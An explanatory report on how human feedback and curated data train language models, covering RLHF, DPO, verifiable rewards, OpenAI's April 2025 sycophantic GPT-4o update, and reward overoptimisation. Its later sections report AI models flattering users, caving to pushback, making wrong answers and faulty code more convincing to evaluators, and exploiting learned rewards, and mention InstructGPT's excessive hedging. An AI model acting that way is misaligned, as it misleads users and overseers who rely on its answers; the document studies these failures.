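# Getting more from curated data and human feedback in training large language models

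## How human feedback and chosen data enter training

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on trillions of words that people wrote for other purposes, then on much smaller collections that people selected, wrote or judged in order to make the model behave in a particular way. Downloading a web page costs almost nothing, but writing a good answer from scratch or carefully judging which of two answers is better takes a person's time. Developers therefore want to know how to get more out of each human judgement, and how much a model gains when they choose its training text with care instead of simply adding more of it.

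InstructGPT and Olmo 3 illustrate these stages. OpenAI described InstructGPT in 2022, applying a method to general instructions that researchers had earlier tried on simulated robots, Atari games and text summarisation. The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 family of models along with every dataset used to train them, so anyone can count the training data.

### Pretraining and midtraining

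In pretraining, the model receives unlabeled text one token at a time (a token is about three quarters of an English word). The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that comes next in the text more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from web crawls, with academic PDFs converted to plain text as a new source. The public wrote this material, and the developers removed duplicates, set the proportions of the different sources and repeated the documents they rated higher.

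Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't necessarily answer a request. In an example chosen for illustration in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), a French prompt asks for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, the base model, produced a list of further story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

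Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected dataset. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering. To prepare the model for later stages, Ettinger and colleagues also included instructions with responses and "thinking traces", texts that work through a problem before answering it. They tested candidate sources individually in small runs, then tested whole mixtures, judging each mixture partly by how well the resulting model responded to post-training. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents taught the model to handle long inputs.

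These stages take most of the computing. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including nine days of post-training. The earlier stages also limit what the later ones can do. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* that pretraining has already largely shaped a model's behaviour by the time post-training begins.

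### Demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. Its data are prompts paired with responses worth imitating, and the model learns to predict those responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, whom it hired through Upwork and Scale AI. They wrote responses to some of the roughly 13,000 training prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, and the rest came from customers of OpenAI's API. OpenAI had little alternative at the start, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to a model that did not follow them.

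Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting held-out demonstrations, which is usually a sign to stop training, but human raters preferred the results of further passes. Matching a person's answer word for word is evidently a poor measure of whether an answer is good, which is why the recipe does not end with this stage.

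Today's supervised datasets are far larger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which re-ran the Olmo 3 recipe in its experiments, reports 2.1 million examples in the recipe's supervised stage, about 160 times the number in InstructGPT's. Forty people could not write that many by hand, and Ettinger and colleagues relied partly on language models to write the thinking traces.

### From choices to a reward

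People find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a core reason comparisons work so well as training data. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a contractor supplied many comparisons after reading a prompt once.

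These comparisons train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. What links the number to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the rater should choose A with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73, or about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same answer, because only the difference counts. With a difference of 0, each response has an even chance of being chosen, and with a difference of 3, the higher-scoring one has a 95% chance.

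Training uses the formula in reverse, fitting the scores to the raters' choices. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Picking B pushes the two scores towards each other much harder than picking A pushes them apart. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they predict raters' choices as well as the network can.

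InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and were only slightly less accurate, at 69.6%, for labellers left out of training. But to save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so there is no way to tell whether a given label reflects a careless click or a real difference of opinion.

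A comparison also leaves out how much better the better answer is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives an example with two types of action. Type A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Type B is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise takes it to be worth nothing. The evaluator will choose A in 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit will score A above B by 0.41, even though B is worth at least four times as much on average.

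Buying human preference data is slow and expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with much of the early data unusable, and puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000. That would have added nearly a fifth to the computing cost of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which was $2.75 million at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Developers also ideally buy new comparisons after improving a model. Comparisons help most when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative, because different models make different mistakes. For these reasons, many newer teams skip human comparisons and use a language model to judge responses instead.

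### Optimising the reward

In the last stage of the InstructGPT recipe, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. The model in training is now called the policy. The data are only prompts, about 31,000 of them, with no human labels at all; the human judgement arrives through the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring responses more probable, in small steps. What it maximises is

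average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π₀ a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the frozen copy does. It is zero when the two models are identical.

Without the reward, the policy would do best by continuing to imitate demonstrations. The KL penalty discourages it from moving to responses unlike anything the reward model learned from, where the reward model's scores mean little. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without the penalty often end up writing nonsense that scores well, an extreme case of overoptimisation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety, since otherwise the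 policy could settle on a single high-scoring answer.

The constant β sets how heavily the objective weighs the penalty for moving away from π₀ against the reward. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response under π₀ by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.1. At the lower value, the reward model's scores override what the earlier stages taught.

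Ouyang and colleagues found that their policy had become worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. A stronger KL penalty did not fix this and lowered the reward considerably. They fixed most of it by adding a third term to the objective, which trained the policy on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning.

The method became well known for its results. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data had been kept out of training. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with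 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the preference for InstructGPT depended on using judges whose taste the model had learned, or on test prompts that suited a model built for instructions. Labellers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and so did labellers comparing responses to prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Even so, "better" here means better to a few dozen mostly English-speaking contractors working from OpenAI's instructions. InstructGPT hedged excessively on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

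### Direct preference optimisation

The method so far needs a separate reward model and a policy that keeps generating text during training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither. They start from the solution just given, in which the best policy equals π₀ times exp(r/β), rescaled, and solve it for the reward. The reward of a response is then β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. This lets one train the policy directly on the recorded choices, using the reward model's loss with β × log(π/π₀) in place of the score. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger where the policy ranks the two in the wrong order. In tests on sentiment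 control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO. It still depends on the preference data and β, so most of the problems that either can cause remain. Olmo 3 uses DPO, with about 150,000 pairs in the version that *Alignment Pretraining* reproduces.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a learned reward because a program can check the output, either by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such checks in place of a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that a check returns the same score every time, needs almost no resources, and has fewer flaws for a policy to exploit than a reward model does. It advises making tasks checkable wherever possible, though open-ended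 helpfulness is mostly hard to check this way.

A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Song (2026) summarises in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. The model answers the same prompt several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above the average and the others 0.25 below it, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

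That makes tasks of the right difficulty valuable, and human experts have partly moved from judging answers to building tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) measures the gains from such tasks. The researchers trained an open Nvidia model separately on each of five datasets that experts had built for the data company Surge AI, with no supervised stage and no KL penalty. The software engineering set raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%. A set of single requests with complicated constraints raised the score on a benchmark of multi-turn conversations by 8.3 points, although the training data contained no such conversations. Training on one dataset at a time makes these figures useful, because most published recipes mix their data, so their gains cannot be traced to any one source.

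Checkable rewards have not replaced other training signals. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made checkable rewards famous in 2025, was trained first with rule-based rewards and then with supervised and preference-based methods to improve its language, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026). *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a study of how well training with each kind of reward transfers to the other's tasks, finds that checkers dominate in the literature for mathematics and logic, while learned rewards are used for open-ended prompts.

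Developers' reports show that people still judge tone, helpfulness in open conversation and the handling of vague requests, though often indirectly. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia ran two stages of reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, then a separate stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. For this kind of training, two sister models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), use HelpSteer3, a public set of human comparisons, and votes from Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers, together with machine-written safety data. Their reward model is a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a Chinese open-weight model, combines rules with two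 kinds of learned reward for general behaviour. It also uses responses by human experts in training to keep the model's style close to natural human writing.

The boundary between verifiable rewards and other feedback is shifting, and the names of training stages no longer reliably mark it. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes chat and safety, alongside mathematics and code, in a single stage labelled as verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues use the same name for a stage whose prompts they describe as partly non-verifiable. It is even harder to establish how much human judgement goes into the most widely used models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

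### Where the method can fail

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF by the part of the process where they arise. They also separated tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, from fundamental ones, which only a different method could overcome. The table gives examples of each.

| Part of the process | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Raters are unrepresentative, hurried or occasionally malicious | People judge difficult work badly and can be misled; better feedback costs more |
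| Reward model | Testing it is difficult and expensive | One score cannot represent people who disagree; the model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels; a policy will exploit its errors |
| Policy | Training is unstable; outputs lose variety; attackers find weaknesses | The policy can pursue a wrong goal in new situations even if every reward was correct |

They add a group of problems, all tractable, that come from training the reward model and the policy together. The policy determines which responses people see, so an error in the reward can keep the examples that would correct it out of the data.

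The division by parts is the more durable half of this scheme because a developer can use it to see where a given remedy can help. For example, a perfect checker for mathematics would remove the problems in the first two rows of the table for that subject, but not those in the third. The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is looser, and Casper and colleagues themselves call it soft. Their survey lists sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, under both the tractable problem of biased evaluators and the fundamental problem that people can be misled. Better raters would cure sycophancy if biased raters cause it, but could only reduce it if it comes from optimising approval as such.

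### More data and better data

Collecting more data of the same kind reduces random error but not systematic error. If raters sometimes click the wrong button, four times as many comparisons will roughly halve the noise in an estimated preference. But if raters share a liking for long answers, more comparisons will only confirm that preference more firmly. Similarly, Casper and colleagues point out that several different reward models can fit even unlimited data equally well. Whether a developer needs more examples or different ones depends on which kind of error is larger, which can't be determined from the size of the dataset.

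In an early example, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on their own demonstrations, from a pool of about 13,000 prompts. They also fine-tuned it on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. In comparisons with the model trained on demonstrations, the FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the public collections favouring tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming. The comparison used customers' prompts, so "better" data meant data closer to the intended use. The models trained on the public collections might well have won on a test of classification.

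Sencar and colleagues report a smaller, more recent case in which seven scholars wrote, edited or checked some 2,800 demonstrations in Arabic and English over about a year. The demonstrations follow principles from Islamic ethics and law. A prompt was kept only if at least one of three existing models had answered it unacceptably, so nearly every example addressed an observed fault. In blind comparisons on 150 new prompts, experts preferred the model trained with these demonstrations to the one trained without them in 51.3% of judgements, and the reverse in 14.4%. Adding 5,400 preference pairs brought little further gain, with experts preferring the new model in 28.0% of judgements and the previous one in 20.9%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.166).

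The experiment does not prove that quality matters more than quantity, because the second step changed the kind of signal as well as the amount, and it started from a model that the first step had already improved. To separate the two effects, researchers could test quantity by adding more examples drawn in the same way, and test quality by keeping the number fixed while changing how the examples are chosen or written. For instance, they could filter demonstrations or select which comparisons people judge.

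A third option is to use the same data better. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their labellers' rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same response appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on held-out comparisons.

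## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on approval

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its assistant ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Human feedback had misled the company twice. OpenAI had included users' ratings in the training reward, and users' favourable reactions had then persuaded it to release the update.

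### What changed, and why the update shipped

OpenAI explained the incident in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and gave details of the training and tests.

When OpenAI updates a model, its reinforcement learning stage combines several reward signals. These cover correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec (the company's statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in its first post, the company described such clicks as an established part of its training, so it is unclear how much the new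 signal differed from earlier practice.

The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI did not disclose how it weighted the signals or what the primary one consisted of.

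The tests before release gave mixed results. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Expert testers, who talk to each candidate model, did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable evaluation and A/B results than to these impressions and released the update.

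The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment checks, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates. It also said it was revising its use of feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, but users can judge bad advice better after they have lived with its consequences.

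### How training turns approval into flattery

A developer wants good answers but can usually reward only answers that look good to someone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person judges it correct, and the score it gets from a reward model or other substitute for that person. Reinforcement learning raises the score, and quality rises too if the score mostly matches correctness. But agreeing with the user, sounding confident and writing at length can also win approval without making an answer more accurate, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. Researchers have measured how quality eventually falls while a learned reward keeps rising.

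A small example shows how little bias this takes. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that the model can either correct it or give a flattering wrong answer. Raters choose the flattering answer in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a difference in reward of log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. If the model gave each answer half the time before reinforcement learning, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.20/β):

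| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model flatters exactly as often as raters prefer flattery. At the lower values, it almost never gives the non-flattering answer, even though that answer won 45% of the comparisons. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. At β = 0.1, a model that started at 10% would reach 45%, while one that never flattered would still never do so.

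Real flattery varies in how easy it is to spot. Suppose nine in ten flattering answers are plausible and win 55% of comparisons against the correct answer, while the tenth contains a glaring error and wins only 10%. The plausible ones score 0.20 above the correct answer and the glaring ones 2.20 below it, so flattering answers score slightly worse on average. Very light training (β = 10) makes flattery slightly rarer. After strong training (β = 0.1), the model flatters 87% of the time, because training has removed the glaring kind and multiplied the plausible kind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that this reversal can happen in general, because the effect of strong optimisation depends on the highest-scoring responses of each type, not their average. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, could miss the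 problem.

### Sycophancy in preference data

An advantage of five percentage points is realistic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. They then used those features to predict the raters' choices and were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped a response win.

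The same researchers found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user objected to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

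To test whether people prefer agreeable falsehoods, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated replies to a user who believed each one. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the error above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it favored the sycophantic reply in 45% of cases. Five crowd-workers compared each pair of replies without internet access. They also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Much of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore come from people liking fuller answers and being unable to check them.

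Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses (best-of-N sampling) led to fewer responses that adopted users' wrong answers or repeated their mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

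Shapira and colleagues offer the explanation for such mixed results that the reward is higher for agreement on some prompts and for correction on others. For each prompt containing a user's false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This is the most direct evidence that the reward itself drives the change, although they obtained the responses by instructing a model to agree or to correct, and a model without those instructions may produce different ones.

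The raters in these experiments also differed from ChatGPT's users. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers judged replies to someone else's misconception, whereas a person who clicks thumbs-up has usually asked the question and may hold the belief that the answer endorses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings by the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophantic rewards than ratings by independent people, because raters favour responses that match their own opinions. They did not test this. If they are right, adding clicks from hundreds of millions of users to the judgements of a few dozen contractors would increase both the amount of feedback and its bias.

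### Approval without correctness

Since crowd-workers had difficulty with hard misconceptions, a model trained on approval might get better at hiding its errors. Wen and colleagues looked for this by measuring approval and correctness separately, before and after reinforcement learning. Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of some 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

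Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model, a Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models' answers, and the other on human judgements of similar answers and arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests themselves.

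| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. They found the trained model's invented quotations and statistics more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could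 pass every test the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues presented this as a product of ordinary training, but that claim has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code for a post on the ICLR conference's blog, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and found that it cut the stories to 482 tokens during reinforcement learning. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. Because the policy lacked the information to learn to answer correctly and the reward models lacked the information to check its answers, persuasiveness was the main thing left to learn. About a third of the programming prompts were also incomplete.

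Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full stories, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they truncated the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, as in the original study, but kept their other changes, most of the gain disappeared. The original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still did not return. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the experiment with the other reward model, so their result overturns one part of the study and casts doubt on the rest.

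*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that truncation is common in widely used training software, and that withholding the story imitates a person with no time to check a long text. The second point has some merit, since people do rate answers about documents they haven't read, but a developer can foresee and avoid that situation. Training can still make wrong answers more convincing if the judge cannot check the truth, while a reward learned from human preferences can make answers more accurate if the relevant text is available. The size of the effect under good practice remains unknown.

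### What a corrected reward can do

Several experiments suggest that correcting the reward reduces sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of the Claude 2 reward model, without any new human data, by inserting a request for truthful answers before the conversation it was scoring. Best-of-N selection with this version gave consistently less sycophantic responses than with the original. They also had the original and an ideal judge, which always prefers a truthful response, select from 4,096 responses by a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses chosen by the original were sycophantic, against about 25% for the ideal judge. Wen and colleagues found that rewarding actual correctness raised accuracy and produced a model that misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong.

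A perfect judge of truth is rarely available, so Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with the 55% win rate, the penalty would be 0.20, equal to the flattering answer's advantage, and the model would still flatter half the time, as it did at the start. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

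The penalty requires a way to detect when the model agrees with the user and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Without the second, it will also punish the model for agreeing with people who are right. Agreement can also be implicit in what an answer emphasises or leaves out. If the detector is imperfect, training can teach the model to exploit its errors, just as it can with errors in the reward model. It is not yet known whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of preference training.

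Some sycophancy also arises before any reward is applied, so a better reward cannot remove it at its source. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training. They compared each model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions with and without someone's claim that a particular option was correct. This separates the claim's influence from the model's initial confidence, which matters because a confident model can keep its answer even if the claim shifts its probabilities a lot. Every base model already deferred to such claims, and did so more when they came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But base models largely kept their answers when a user merely objected, while every post-trained model dropped its answer more often than its base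 did.

Some of the post-trained models had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so learning from comparisons is not the only way a model can come to give in. However, the example responses used for fine-tuning could have come from models that had already learned to do so. Yao and colleagues note that other studies from 2026 disagree about the stage at which the behaviour appears, partly because they measure it differently. Their own tests cover small models and multiple-choice questions, a setting quite different from a chatbot encouraging somebody's rash decision. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy has not examined how people perceive the responses, even though flattery involves a listener as well as a speaker.

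### Whether human feedback was at fault

One reply is that OpenAI weighted and tested its signals badly, and that human feedback itself was not to blame. The company's own account supports much of this. An earlier mixture of rewards had kept sycophancy under control, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data carried useful information, and the deployment tests did not measure sycophancy. Some of the people who tried the model also noticed that something was off, and their observations were a form of human feedback.

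The weighting of combined rewards could by itself produce such a failure. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two changes to the training each favour the flattering answer by 0.15. With either change alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.05, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. A developer who tests the changes separately will approve both. OpenAI tests many of its adjustments independently before combining them. It then evaluates the combined model, but in April 2025 that evaluation did not measure sycophancy.

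The 2026 preprint *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues, by contrast, that sycophancy is built into training on positive preferences, because a choice between two responses cannot convey everything a rater values, and agreement is one of the simple features it does convey. If so, no amount of preference data would cure it. The argument holds for more data of the same kind, but it goes too far as a claim about preference training in general, because the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored correction above agreement on most prompts, and optimising against them on those prompts reduced sycophancy.

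OpenAI's A/B test, in which users liked the combined model, weakens the defence of human feedback. Because users' approval was part of both the reward and the evidence for release, a bias common to both could go unnoticed. Better weighting of the reward signals would not have revealed this without a check that did not depend on pleasing users, such as questions with known answers or experts instructed to look for flattery.

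It is still unknown how much the thumbs signal contributed to the failure. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". To find out, it would have to train the same update without users' ratings and with them at several weights, and measure sycophancy each time. Neither of its posts reports such a comparison.

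## What happens when a learned reward is optimised too far

The GPT-4o update was a single failure with undisclosed settings, so outsiders cannot tell from it how far a learned reward can be optimised before results get worse. Measuring this directly would require a great many human judgements at many points in training, because the differences are small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided that expense by using a model in place of human judges, a design that later studies have largely kept. Researchers had often observed overoptimisation before, but this OpenAI paper described it with a curve that could be fitted and extrapolated.

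### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. A policy fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always choosing the response it scored higher. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against a proxy and recorded the gold scores of the same responses, so they could see how true quality changed as optimisation raised the proxy score.

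They optimised by best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of n responses and leaves the model unchanged, and by reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

To measure how far either method had gone, they used the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, and defined

d = √KL(π ‖ π₀).

The square root of the KL divergence, d, is convenient because KL behaves like a squared distance, and the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly, from 1.4 for the best of 10 responses to 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

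### The two curves

With scores shifted so that the starting policy averages zero, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β × exp(α/β − 1).

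If α is 0.8 and β is 0.16 in the best-of-n formula, the peak is at d = 0.8/0.32 = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt to reach.

| Responses drawn | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

The first ten responses bring 72% of the available gain. Past 1,400 responses, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward falls, so a developer who saw only the proxy would have no reason to stop.

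Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. With invented values of 0.6 for α and 0.2 for β, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, so the divergence is about 55. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare methods. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

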